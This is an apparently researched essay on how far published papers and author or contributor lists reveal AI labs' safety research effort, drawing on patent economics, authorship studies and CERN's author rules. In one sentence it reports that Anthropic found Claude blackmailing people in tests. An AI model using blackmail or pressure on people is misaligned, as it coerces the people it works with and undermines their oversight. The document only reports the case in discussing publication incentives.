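Most AI companies publish little or nothing in the scientific literature. John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford, led a study of all 317 AI companies that were private and worth over $1 billion at any time between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never produced a paper or preprint with one of their own researchers as first or corresponding author, as Xu (2026) reports in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper"). OpenAI accounted for almost 40% of all citations in the study, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. The study didn't count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies now prefer.

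Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told the reporters that patents can protect a drug company's published findings, while an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance. The standard example is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Xu quotes another researcher as saying that Google patented parts of the transformer but that nobody pays Google for it.

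Companies publish anyway, for several reasons. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviews decades of research and sorts the motives into five groups: getting access to outside knowledge, attracting and keeping researchers, supporting a patent strategy, building a reputation, and helping to sell products. The evidence for the hiring motive is unusually direct. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Scott Stern, 2004) compares job offers that the same biologists received from different employers. Employers who let their scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries, so scientists in effect gave up some salary for permission to publish.

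All of this applies to safety research. A lab may also want its competitors to copy its safety research, which is a motive for publishing that capabilities research lacks. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it hopes other developers will take inspiration from its safety goals and publish their own.

Delaney and colleagues examined why companies would research each safety topic, considering reputation, regulation and whether the research makes products more useful. They did this partly to adjust for unpublished work. A company's incentive to do a kind of research can be very different from its incentive to publish it.

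Delaney and colleagues suspect that the ten robustness papers understate how much robustness work companies do. Companies want models that behave predictably, and customers in fields such as surgery or driving can't use models that don't, but publishing the work could help attackers. For interpretability, the incentives are closer to the opposite. Most customers won't notice interpretability work, but publishing impressive results helps companies hire technical staff.

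Safety evaluations fall in between because the incentive to publish them depends on the result. A company can use a passed test to argue that its model is safe, while a failed one may hurt its reputation. Strauss and colleagues argue more broadly that companies have economic reasons not to study or publicize problems that could reduce sales or attract regulation. *On closed door AI safety research* reports a mild version of this from a former policy researcher at OpenAI, who said publishing had become much harder "if you're publishing a problem without also publishing a solution."

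Public reactions can strengthen that reluctance. When Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed people in tests, many news stories vilified the model, and a commenter on the same post complained that the company was being punished for its openness. The post also cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which found that self-driving car companies kept crash data to themselves partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge. Still, the post's author thinks that most unpublished safety research at AI labs stays unpublished because writing papers takes time and many results seem too small to be worth it.

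### Publishing to look good

If funders, job applicants or regulators started to judge labs by the share of their papers that are about safety, a lab could raise its share without doing any more safety work. A lab that had produced ten safety papers and ten capabilities papers could raise its share from 50% to 67% by splitting each safety paper in two, or by withholding five of the capabilities papers. It could also publish internal safety notes that it would otherwise have kept private, or label a paper on following instructions as alignment research.

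Universities offer some evidence of what happens when publishing is rewarded. In the 1990s Australia began to distribute part of its university research money by publication count. Linda Butler (2003), in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, found that output rose sharply, with the largest increases in lower-impact journals. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström (2017) disputed her conclusion that quality suffered, but not that output rose. Labs have less to gain than those universities did, because no large sum of money depends on their paper counts. But the Future of Life Institute already includes safety papers in an index that grades labs, and adding blog posts takes little effort.

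Reputation may already influence where labs publish. A commenter on *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog* argues that a separate company website does little for readers, who could find the same research on a forum, and mainly serves to attach the company's brand to the work. OpenAI says it wants to share ideas earlier and get feedback on them. Both can be true, and either motive would have the same effect on a paper count.

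Publishing more safety work can be useful even if a lab doesn't do more of it. Other labs can use a safety technique once it is public, and outside researchers can check it and avoid duplicating it. A score that led labs to publish work they had held back might do more good than an accurate estimate of their effort, but it would no longer be useful as an estimate.

### What economists learned from patents

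Economists faced much the same problem when they used patents to estimate how much inventive work companies did. They could often see only the patents, and they knew that some companies patented more readily than others. But unlike people who study AI labs, they had R&D spending figures for many companies to compare the patents with.

Zvi Griliches (1990) reviewed the evidence on how R&D spending relates to patents in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*. Differences in R&D spending accounted for around 90% of the variation in patents across companies, so a company that spent much more than another usually had many more patents. When a company raised its R&D spending, its patents tended to rise at about the same time, but changes in spending accounted for only around 30% of the variation in its patents over time.

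The good fit across companies is weaker evidence about AI labs than it looks. Much of it presumably comes from size, since larger companies do more research and file more patents. An observed safety share divides size out, which leaves something closer to the harder question of how companies of similar size differ. Patents also have to pass the same legal test at the same office, whereas each lab decides for itself what to release and what to call a paper.

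The weak fit over time is a reason for caution about trends like the ones Finke drew for three labs. Griliches also describes a trend that was almost entirely an artifact. The number of patents granted in the United States fell during the 1970s, which looked like a decline in American inventiveness. Much of the fall came from changes in how the patent office processed applications, and the sharp dip in 1979 happened because the office lacked the money to print patents it had already approved. Economists could discover this because the office kept public records of applications as well as grants, whereas AI labs publish no list of the papers their reviewers have delayed or rejected.

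### Silence as evidence

The most famous inference about unpublished research concerns the atomic bomb, and David Holloway recounts it in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In early 1942 Flyorov, now an air force lieutenant stationed near Voronezh, went to the university library there to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

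He was right, and he had good reasons to think so. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics, with around a hundred papers in the first year after its discovery, so the silence was conspicuous. Many people at different universities had stopped publishing on it at the same time. Physicists had also openly discussed the possibility of a bomb, which gave governments an obvious motive for secrecy. Many physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar, but that alone would hardly explain why fission papers disappeared from the journals.

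Silence supports secret work to the extent that it is more likely with secret work than without it. Suppose, for illustration, that Flyorov thought the silence was 90% likely if there was a secret bomb project and 5% likely if there wasn't. Noticing the silence should then have multiplied his odds on a secret project by 18. Suppose also that an AI lab has never published on protecting its models from attack. If that silence is 90% likely for a lab with a large secret program and 80% likely for a lab with hardly any, the odds that this lab has a large secret program should rise by a factor of only about 1.1.

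Even a strong inference of this kind is little help in estimating the amount of work. American physicists began to withhold fission papers in 1940, when the government was still spending very little on uranium research. Their silence showed that they considered the subject dangerous, but it would have looked much the same if the project had stayed small.

*Hooray for stepping out of the limelight* attempts a similar inference about an AI lab. It suggests that DeepMind had been deliberately avoiding publicity and withholding some of its research, and praises it for doing so. But it also offers another explanation, that DeepMind was focusing less on large language models and had results that were harder to hype. Flyorov could largely rule out a loss of interest in fission, but an outsider who notices that a lab has stopped publishing on a safety topic usually can't rule out a loss of interest,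 because labs often change direction. The lab may also have closed the team, as OpenAI did in 2024 when it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people.

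## How well do authorship and contribution statements track who did the work?

A count of papers doesn't show how many people worked on each one. Author lists may help estimate this, as may contribution statements, the notes in many journal articles describing what each author did. Checking them requires a second record of who did the work, which outsiders don't have for AI labs. For universities, researchers have checked them against payrolls, surveys, code repositories and the formatting commands inside manuscripts. These records suggest that author lists are a fair guide to who led a project but don't reliably show how many people worked on it or for how long.

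### Payrolls against author lists

The best evidence comes from payrolls. In *Women are credited less in science than men* (2022), Ross, Glennon and colleagues used records from 20 American universities that account for over 40% of the country's academic research spending. The records show which research grants paid each person's wages in each pay period, and the person's job title. They defined a team as a faculty member who drew on grants every year from 2013 to 2016, plus everyone else paid from the same grants. This gave them 9,778 teams with 128,859 people. They searched for those people's names on the 39,426 articles and 7,675 patents that the teams produced from 2014 to 2016.

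Only 17% of the people appeared as an author or inventor even once.

| Job | Share of all staff | Ever an author or inventor | Women | Men | Share of everyone with credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 15% | 45.7% | 41.3% | 48.9% | 40% |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 9% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 27.3% | 13% |
| Graduate students | 24% | 18.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 27% |
| Research staff | 35% | 8.6% | 6.6% | 11.0% | 18% |
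| Undergraduates | 17% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 3% |

The last column, derived from the first two columns of numbers, shows that the author lists alone would be misleading. These teams had more than twice as many research staff as professors, but their author lists included more than twice as many professors as research staff.

The other 83% can't all have done work that deserved credit. Some spent only a short time on a team, and some of their papers presumably came out after 2016. Payroll records link a person to a grant, which may pay for several projects, so they don't show who worked on a particular paper. They also omit anyone who worked without charging time to a grant.

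Men were more likely than women to get credit at every rank. Women's more junior jobs explain part of the overall gap. But when Ross and colleagues compared people on the same team, and adjusted for job title and days worked, women were still 13% less likely than men to appear on any given article and 58% less likely to appear on a patent. The gap was not significant for articles with no citations, but was about 20% for those with 25. According to the paper's *Author Correction* (2023), the gap remained after the adjustments in nine of 13 fields for articles and eight of 13 for patents.

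Some of these women may have been working on other projects within the same team. Ross and colleagues also surveyed published scientists, and 43% of the women and 38% of the men who replied said they had been left off a paper they had contributed to. Of those who gave a reason, 49% of women and 39% of men said that others had underestimated their contribution, while 25% of women and 38% of men said that their contribution hadn't justified authorship. Fewer than a tenth of the scientists who received the survey replied, and because it went only to published scientists, it missed people who had never been credited on a paper.

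Differences between ranks matter most for estimating effort, because they can make teams of equal size look unequal. Suppose 46% of senior researchers and 9% of support staff are ever named on a paper, roughly the rates for faculty and research staff above. A team of 60 senior researchers and 40 support staff would then have about 31 members named on papers, while a team of 20 senior researchers and 80 support staff would have about 16.

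### Honorary and ghost authors

An honorary author is someone listed on a paper without having contributed substantially to it, such as a department head who expects to be named on every paper from the department. A ghost author contributed substantially but isn't listed. Two surveys of medical journals, from 1998 and 2011, found honorary authors on 18–19% of articles and ghost authors on 8–11%, according to Larivière, Desrochers and colleagues (2016), in *Contributorship and division of labor in knowledge production*.

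The ghost figure is compatible with Ross's survey, in which roughly 40% of scientists had been left off a paper, because it is a share of articles and the survey result covers whole careers. A scientist who works on 20 papers, with a 2.5% chance of being left off each, has a 40% chance of being left off at least one.

These rates also depend heavily on what counts as a substantial contribution. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to have contributed substantially to the design or the data, helped to draft or critically revise the text, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of it. The Ecological Society of America has a looser rule. *Author contributions to ecological publications* (Logan, Bean and Myers, 2017) applied both rules to a survey of ecology papers. Among middle authors (everyone except the first and last), 63%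 did not meet the medical editors' rule and 24% did not meet the ecologists' rule. For last authors, the figures were 60% and 37%.

Many of the people who fail the medical editors' rule did real work, so they shouldn't count as honorary authors when measuring effort. A technician who ran experiments for a year but never worked on the manuscript would fail, while a professor who only suggested the idea and revised the draft might pass.

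Honorary and ghost authors sometimes cancel out when they work for the same institution, but not when they work for different ones. Suppose four people at a company and one at a university do the work for a paper, but the author list omits two of the company's engineers and includes a university professor who did nothing. Fractional counting would then credit the company with 2/4 of the paper, although its employees were 4/5 of the people who did the work.

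### What contribution statements add

Contribution statements could solve part of this problem by separating the person who ran the experiments from the person who commented on the draft. Larivière and colleagues studied how authors used these statements in 87,002 papers, mostly in biology and medicine, from the journals of the Public Library of Science (PLOS). PLOS requires a statement with every article and used five standard tasks to describe contributions.

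| Task | Share of authors who did it | Average years since first publication |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzed the data | 51% | 10.5 |
| Performed the experiments | 49% | 6.8 |
| Conceived and designed the experiments | 46% | 13.2 |
| Wrote the paper | 45% | 12.6 |
| Contributed materials or analysis tools | 35% | 12.7 |

Fewer than half of all authors had helped to write their paper. First authors took part in more than 82% of the tasks in every field and last authors in roughly 60–68%, while the figure for middle authors was as low as 42% in biomedical research. Authors who did only one task had most often performed experiments. An author's position in the list is therefore some evidence of how much they contributed, at least in fields that don't list authors alphabetically, and a counting method that gives every author an equal share ignores it.

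In 2015, medical journals and standards organizations replaced the journals' various lists of tasks with a common one, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT. Its 14 roles include software, data curation and project administration. *Investigating the division of scientific labor using the Contributor Roles Taxonomy* (Larivière, Pontille and Sugimoto, 2021) examines how the division of labor varies with team size and author position in 30,054 PLOS papers from 2017 and 2018. For someone studying an AI lab, the most useful change is the separate role for software, because the old PLOS list might have put a programmer under "analysis tools" with someone who had lent a microscope.

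Listing more roles still doesn't show how many hours each person worked. PLOS papers in the 2016 study had about seven authors on average, so a typical statement credits three or four people with performing the experiments. The statement would be the same whether each of them spent 300 hours or one spent 1,000 and the others ten each.

In a 2017 paper in *Science Advances*, Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler compared author order with contribution statements in over 12,000 articles and surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors. Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* (2017) summarizes the results. The statements describe the type of work each author did but contain little about how much, especially where several authors share a task. They often don't match author order. Researchers find statements helpful for learning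 about a colleague's skills, but they still rely on author order to judge who did most of the work, and only a minority consider statements more useful than order.

Few journals ask authors for detailed contribution statements. Of ten prominent journals that Sauermann and Haeussler examined, two offered a standard template and one required authors to specify levels of contribution.

The people who write a contribution statement also benefit from what is in it. Scientists told Ross and colleagues that senior researchers often decide who gets credit by unwritten rules, and one said her department heads had used publications "as reward and punishment." A junior researcher who needs a job reference from the professor who decides credit has good reason not to dispute the statement. Custom also affects how statements assign work. Physicists' statements divide tasks unusually evenly, which Larivière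 and colleagues attribute more to the field's tradition of sharing credit than to equal work. Some physics experiments list every member alphabetically.

### Leaders and supporters

In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) measured team hierarchy using 89,575 contribution statements from *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. They grouped the 25 most common activities by how often the same person did them together, which gave three roles. Leaders conceive, design, lead, supervise, coordinate, interpret and write. Direct supporters do work such as collecting data, performing experiments and analyzing results. Indirect supporters mostly provide, comment, discuss and edit.

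They then defined a paper's L-ratio:

L-ratio = authors with a leading role / all authors

A ten-author paper with four leaders has an L-ratio of 0.4. The average was 0.38 in *Nature* and *Science*, 0.43 in *PLOS ONE* and 0.45 in *PNAS*. The contribution statements in these journals therefore give more than half of a typical paper's authors only a supporting role.

Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to guess each author's role from clues such as career length, past publications and position in the author list, and applied it to 16.4 million papers. About 79% of the authors it labeled as leaders were leaders according to the statements, and it found about 79% of the leaders identified in the statements. Its estimates of the L-ratio had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported values, so they captured a little under half of the variation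 between papers. That may be good enough for studying trends across millions of papers, but it is a weak basis for describing one lab that has published 40. Because the model learned from contribution statements, its estimates also reflect any habits authors have in describing their own work.

According to these estimates, the share of papers on which leaders were a minority rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. Author lists have grown partly by adding supporters, so the number of names on a paper is now a worse guide to how many people directed the work.

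The L-ratio is no better as a measure of hours. It counts a student who spent a year performing and analyzing experiments as a supporter, and a professor who spent an afternoon helping to interpret them as a leader. *Not Just Large* (2026), a study of hierarchy in East Asian science, uses the same definition, which classes anyone who did a single leading task as a leader. This kind of analysis could be quite useful to an outsider who wants to know who sets the direction of a lab's safety research. But it could be worse for estimating staff time than counting every name equally, because it gives the least weight to the people who probably put in the most hours.

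### Traces in code and text

Software projects keep a log of who changed what, which doesn't depend on anyone's later account. *Code Contribution and Credit in Science* (Brown, Slaughter and Weber, 2025) matched research papers' listed authors to the accounts that had changed the papers' code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study excluded very small and very large teams, papers without citations, and projects that continued long after publication, which left 19,900 papers. About 88% of these came from Papers with Code, a site that linked machine learning papers to their software, so this is the test closest to what AI labs do.

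Brown and colleagues found that 28.6% of the papers had at least one code contributor whom they couldn't match to an author. The abstract says these people "received no formal authorship recognition," which overstates the result. The matching program compared names and usernames, and it tended to fail when, for example, a Chinese researcher used an English first name on GitHub. When Brown and colleagues checked 200 of the unmatched people by hand, 39% were missing from the author list, 30.5% were authors the program had failed to recognize, and 30.5% couldn't be classified. About half of the people in this last group owned the repository, so many of them were probably authors too.

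Applying those percentages to the 28.6% suggests that between 11% and 20% of papers left out someone who had worked on the code. The figure could be a little higher, because some papers had several unmatched people. Most of the omitted contributions were small. Among those who were definitely not authors, half had made less than 3% of the recorded changes to the project. But a quarter had made more than 10%, which on a long project could be weeks of work.

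In the same data, the average paper had 4.8 authors, only one of whom had contributed code. About 70% of first authors had contributed code, compared with 10% of middle authors and 8% of last authors. The gap is probably smaller than it appears in the logs, since one person may upload code that several people wrote. Still, most listed authors on a typical machine learning paper seem to have done little or none of the programming.

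Many scientists write in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which authors can define their own shortcut commands, and they tend to reuse them from paper to paper. Yang, Pei and Wu (2025), in *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, used these shortcuts to infer who wrote 730,914 papers. One paper from 2012 contained 40 shortcuts from its first writer's earlier work and 8 from its second writer's, so the method attributed 5/6 of the writing to the first and 1/6 to the second.

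Yang and colleagues compared the results with about 1,270 contribution statements. Of the authors whom the method identified as writers, 88% had claimed to be writers, but it identified only 69% of those who had made the claim. Some of the other 31% may have written text without using personal shortcuts, and some may have claimed more than they did, but the comparison can't distinguish between these cases.

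A check against editing logs could separate them, but it covered only two papers with 14 authors in total. The correlation between estimated and logged writing was 0.50, which could be chance with so few authors (p = 0.07). The method also tends to miss junior authors, who have had less time to build up shortcuts. Its broad results still agree with the contribution statements that first authors concentrate on the methods and results, and last authors on the introduction and discussion.

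### From universities to companies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from universities and journals, and some of it won't apply to AI labs. Ross's naming rates reflect a workforce that includes many undergraduates and depends on grants. The figures for honorary authors come from medicine, where the head of a laboratory is customarily the last author on everything it produces. A correction factor from an American university would not reliably correct author counts at OpenAI.

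Companies probably undercount support staff too, and the problem may be worse there. Several scientists told Ross and colleagues that people have to push to get onto a paper. University researchers have a strong reason to push, because publications decide who gets jobs and grants, but an engineer who keeps a company's computing cluster running can get promoted without ever appearing on a paper. The weakness that Sauermann and Haeussler found in contribution statements should also apply to companies, since a list of tasks omits hours no matter who employs the authors. Brown's finding that first authors do most of the coding comes largely from machine learning, so it's reasonable to expect something similar in the labs' ordinary research papers. That expectation doesn't extend to the reports that labs publish with new models, some of which credit hundreds of people.

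Companies also have motives that a university team lacks. A company could list more people on a safety paper to make its safety team look large, or fewer to give rival recruiters fewer names to call. The studies of universities don't show which motive is stronger.

A lab's author lists reflect safety's share of its staff accurately only if they leave out the same fraction of safety staff and capabilities staff. Unequal omissions distort that share, just as unequal publication rates distort safety's share of papers. Suppose a lab has 100 people on safety and 900 on capabilities, and 40% of the safety staff but only 20% of the capabilities staff are named on any paper. Outsiders would see 40 safety names and 180 capabilities names, and would put safety at 18% of the staff when it is really 10%. Author lists could well overstate safety's share in this way, because training large models takes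 a lot of engineering that rarely gets anyone named on a research paper.

Even a complete list of names would give a headcount, not full-time equivalents. If a lab's safety papers list 40 authors, all of them could work full-time on safety, or each could spend a quarter of their time on it, which would equal ten full-time researchers.

Outsiders can at least check how much their results depend on treating authors equally. Suppose a lab employs only the first author of a five-author paper. The lab gets 0.2 of the paper if credit is split equally, but 0.5 if half the credit is reserved for the first author. The choice matters for Google DeepMind, whose researchers often appear on safety papers that somebody else led. If a ranking of labs changes with the weights, author lists aren't enough to determine the order.

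A lab could repeat Ross's test on itself, since it has both the payroll and the papers. Without identifying anyone, it could publish the percentage of staff in each department and job type who appeared on a paper that year, which would be enough for outsiders to correct their counts.

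## What do physics papers with thousands of authors show?

In the American university teams that Ross and colleagues studied, most of the staff were never named on a paper. In a large particle physics experiment, by contrast, scientists who work on it for long enough and do a share of the routine work are named on nearly all of its papers.

The best-known examples come from ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each uses an enormous detector to record proton collisions in the Large Hadron Collider. Most of their members work for universities and institutes elsewhere. In 2015 the two experiments combined their measurements of the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle they had discovered three years earlier. The resulting article, *Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass*, has 5,154 authors. Their names and institutions fill 24 of its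 33 pages.

Blaise Cronin, an information scientist, coined the word "hyperauthorship" in 2001 for papers with 100 or more authors, according to UKSG's *Why it’s important to know who did what in a research paper*. He argued that science had traditionally expected an author to write the text, take the credit and answer for any mistakes, and that huge author lists made this hard to sustain. He was more worried about medicine than particle physics. In medicine, honorary authorship was a known problem, and some reformers wanted to replace authors with lists of contributors. Particle physicists had used long author lists for years, and their collaborations checked results internally before publishing them.

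### Joining and leaving the list

Under the constitution CMS (2015) approved that October, an author must be a physicist or doctoral student at a member institution, or an engineer who meets the same conditions. Authors must spend a significant fraction of their working time on CMS and have belonged to it for at least a year. Their institution must also count them when calculating what it owes the experiment in money and technical work.

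Members who registered after January 1, 2015 must do six months of that service work themselves, or four if they registered after July 1, 2025, according to CMS's *Paper Tool Management Website*. They then become authors automatically, though their team leader can remove them from the list.

ATLAS gives each newcomer a qualification task, which is always technical or service work. Argonne's *Potential projects for ATLAS authorship qualification* includes software for validating jets (sprays of particles from a collision) and signal processing for part of the detector. ATLAS's registration form (2017) makes the local team leader responsible for choosing the task and contacting a technical supervisor. ATLAS has since changed its qualification policy, according to *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy* (2025), so details in older accounts may be out of date.

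Both experiments keep people on the author list for a year after they leave. At CMS this also applies to members who have died, and a team leader can object. CMS members who retire or leave the field can sign for up to four extra years, earning four months for each year they were signing members before 2010, the year CMS gives for its first physics paper. A physicist with nine such years could retire and keep signing papers for four years, the usual one plus three more.

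The people who do an analysis don't choose their coauthors. To sign a CMS paper, a person must have been a member on a date CMS sets for that paper. CMS members sign by default but can ask to leave their names off. ATLAS software generates the author list from a membership database shortly before the first draft goes to the whole collaboration.

A few authors qualify for the author list in other ways. CMS can add an outsider who made a significant contribution to a particular paper. ATLAS lets short-term associates, such as theorists with a relevant idea, work on one topic and sign the resulting papers without the usual commitments of money and service.

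### Why people sign papers they didn't write

ATLAS's *JENAS* (2020), a reply to a European working group on recognition for individual physicists, describes a result as the end of a long chain of work. People build and calibrate the detector, write software to reconstruct the collisions, simulate what theory predicts, and only then interpret the data and write the article. ATLAS therefore treats all its members as "equal shareholders of the data" and lists them alphabetically, a practice it says it would not want to give up in any circumstances. CMS groups authors by institution and lists them alphabetically within each.

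The strongest argument for the system is that the people who built the detectors would otherwise get very little credit. Work on the two detectors began in the 1990s, well over a decade before there were collisions to analyze. A physicist who spent those years designing and testing equipment had no new data to publish, while one who arrived in 2010 could start analyzing collisions immediately. If only the people who did the final analysis signed the papers, physicists would have a career incentive to leave the building work to others.

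ATLAS considered a small step in that direction in 2019. It asked a group of members whether individuals should be able to publish technical papers under their own names, using the collaboration's simulations and analysis tools. After four months the group advised against it. It worried that people would develop short-term tools instead of doing slow calibration work, and that they would argue over who belonged on each paper.

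Equal authorship hasn't produced equal status, though. CMS's *Recognition of individuals in large collaborations*, written for the same consultation, says that people value technical work less than work that seems closer to the physics. CMS created a special award for detector work but merged it with another award because people saw the detector award as second-tier.

### How physicists judge each other

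The main argument against the system is that readers can learn almost nothing about what a person did from their name on a paper. A student who led the analysis for two years may have the same publication list as one who spent those years checking cables.

Universities still have to decide which of these physicists to hire. Jeremy Birnholtz, who studies scientific collaboration, interviewed 32 people connected with ATLAS and CMS in the summer of 2004, from first-year graduate students to leaders of the experiments. He used these interviews in *What Does It Mean to Be an Author?* (2006) and in later work. The official author list didn't show which candidates had done good work, so evaluators relied on informal evidence. Small groups of people who know each other well do the analyses, so insiders can often find out who did good work. This is much harder for someone outside the field, and physicists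 who are good at getting noticed presumably have an advantage over quieter colleagues.

Physicists also disagreed about who belonged on the alphabetical author list. One interviewee asked whether it should include a physicist who had "never even set foot in the experiment." Others told Birnholtz that one person's service could qualify a colleague at the same institute. Some senior researchers were spending the last part of their careers on the detector so that their junior colleagues could join once there was data. Birnholtz found his interviewees partly through other interviewees and spoke to them years before the first collisions, so his study is better evidence of what physicists argued about than of how many held each view.

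The experiments have since formalized some of the informal evidence. ATLAS keeps a database of the positions its members have held, and it publishes its reconstruction software, so programmers can show employers what they wrote. It also requires each analysis team to write an internal note listing who did the work and what they contributed. These notes would show much of what the author list leaves out, but outsiders can't read them.

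Both experiments want to keep their analysis notes private. CMS worries that rivals could use its ideas and that its mistakes would become public. A better reason, which both share, is that publishing the notes would draw still more attention to the analysts. Many members never write notes because they are busy repairing equipment or running the detector. ATLAS warns that statistics are easiest to collect on the last steps of the chain of work, and the same caution applies to estimating effort from publications.

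### Reading the list as a staff register

When the membership rule is known, an author list is a fairly good register of the scientific workforce. It may be better than one would expect given that thousands of people sign papers they didn't write, partly because adding authors costs money. A CMS institution's contributions depend on how many authors it has. Doctoral students don't count toward the financial part, but listing anyone else who does no work would increase the institution's bill. In slides for newcomers, CMS (2015) links the author list to about 15 million Swiss francs a year in common running costs.

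The two one-year rules also make it easy to tell which date's membership the list reflects. If everyone at CMS becomes an author exactly a year after joining and stops signing exactly a year after leaving, a list drawn up on January 1, 2026 contains everyone who was a member on January 1, 2025, except people who left before completing their first year. A wave of departures in 2025 would not start to shorten the list until 2026.

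The ATLAS author list includes only members who qualify. ATLAS has over 6,000 active members, but only a little over 2,500 are authors, according to *ATLAS Qualification Interface Refactoring Strategy*. An outsider who treated the author list as the whole workforce would miss more than half of it, but could correct for this because both figures are public.

Such a correction can't show how the members divided their work. The Higgs mass paper would have had the same 5,154 authors whether 20 people or 500 had combined the measurements. Counting names also can't show which of two ATLAS papers from the same month took more effort, because their author lists are almost identical. If an AI lab put every researcher on every paper, its safety and capabilities papers would have the same authors. The lists would show how many researchers the lab had, but not what share of them worked on safety.

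### Records of service work

The experiments keep separate records of service work, mainly to make sure that institutions do their share. They don't use author lists to measure effort.

ATLAS approved its system for dividing operation work among institutions in 2007. According to ATLAS e-News' *Operation tasks in ATLAS* (2008), each institution must do work in proportion to its number of authors and people qualifying to become authors, with a student counting as 0.75 of a person. An institution with eight physicists and four students counts as 11 people. A database stores the hours each member spends on operating and maintaining the detector, processing data and similar tasks. Control-room work makes up about 13% of these activities, according to ATLAS e-News' *Category 1* (2009).

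Slides from one institute in Munich, ATLAS MPP Group's *ATLAS Operation Tasks* (2016), report that the institute, with 32 authors, owed 456 shifts and 8.22 full-time equivalents (FTEs) of expert work that year. That is about 14 shifts and a quarter of an FTE per author.

ATLAS defines an FTE as eight hours a day for 365 days, so a quarter of an FTE is 91 eight-hour days. Adding 14 shifts gives 105 days, or nearly half of a normal working year of 220 days. ALICE, another CERN experiment, assumes 250 working days a year, so 91 days would count as 0.36 of an FTE there instead of 0.25.

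| Experiment | Unit | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Shift | Eight hours, with night and weekend control-room shifts counting 1.3 times |
| ATLAS | FTE of expert work | Eight hours a day for 365 days |
| CMS | Month of service | Six months to qualify as an author, or four for people who registered after July 1, 2025 |
| ALICE | Shift credit | Weighted by the responsibility of the shift, with only an approximate conversion to time |

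Some of these units therefore measure time, while others partly measure how unpleasant the work is or how much responsibility it carries. A member with 13 ATLAS shift credits may have worked 13 ordinary shifts or ten night shifts.

The Munich slides also allow a rare comparison between an author list and a record of work. One part of the institute had 11 authors, two of them no longer active, and several members who had not yet qualified as authors. By October 2016, people who weren't on the author list had earned about 80% of the shift credits that the slides attribute to individuals, and one of them had earned more than half of the total. Listed authors, however, accounted for about three-quarters of the expert work. This is one small group in one unfinished year, but it shows that an accurate list of members can be a poor guide to who is doing a particular job.

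The service records have problems of their own because ATLAS uses the credits to help decide who speaks at conferences. In 2016, the first FTE of service over roughly four years added five points to a member's score, and each further FTE added 1.5, up to a limit of four FTEs. Members therefore had a good reason to get their work recorded. The Munich slides recommended looking for an expert task related to one's current research. This was convenient for researchers but blurred the line between service and research. ATLAS had already found in 2008 that people spent too much time worrying about borderline tasks.

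The records also omit physics analysis, because ATLAS excluded it from its definition of an operation task. A member who spends half the year maintaining the detector and the other half measuring the Higgs boson gets credit in the database only for the maintenance.

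## What can be read from the author and contributor lists of AI labs?

Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models has 3,295 authors, according to Slashdot's *Google Hides Secret Message In Name List of 3,295 AI Researchers*. That is more than ATLAS, an experiment at CERN, lists on a paper. Google doesn't explain what someone had to do to be listed, whereas CERN's requirements for authorship are public. Some other AI reports have headings that show who worked on which task, including safety, which CERN's author lists lack.

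### How labs sign their work

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives its author on the front page as "Gemini Team, Google." The contributors, Comanici, Doi and colleagues, appear in a single 13-page list near the end, without headings, roles or affiliations. A closing note describes them as more than 3,000 people, "including researchers, engineers, and operations staff." A reader who already knows that Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah work on safety can find both names, but can't identify their lesser-known safety colleagues from the list.

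Google DeepMind used two other styles in 2026. In July, *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed et al., 2026) listed contributors alphabetically by surname. In August, *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Knutsen, Prutianova et al., 2026) separated core contributors from other contributors, starred the people who led a workstream, and listed senior figures as "sponsors." Demis Hassabis is listed as a sponsor of DiffusionGemma, but as a contributor like everyone else in the Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 lists.

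OpenAI's lists for GPT-4 are much more informative. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) divides people among dozens of tasks, from pretraining to "training run babysitting," and names the person who handled credit attribution. It lists two alignment co-leads and two co-leads for refusals and model safety. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) also groups people by task. OpenAI asks readers to cite both documents under the company's name, so someone who worked only from bibliographies would miss all of these people. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) cites the GPT-5 system card under a long series of individual names, ordered by first name, which shows who was involved but not what they did.

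Anthropic usually puts only the company's name on its system cards, so its safety staff are named mainly on research papers and blog posts. The GPT-4 technical report lists contributors by area of work, which lets outsiders see who worked on safety, but they can't do this for Claude.

A paper with only a company's name on the front page can still name individual contributors inside. NVIDIA signed *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) as a company but thanked individual contributors at the end. One heading there is "Evaluation, Safety and Release," so someone who measured the model's math scores could be listed alongside someone who tested it for dangerous advice.

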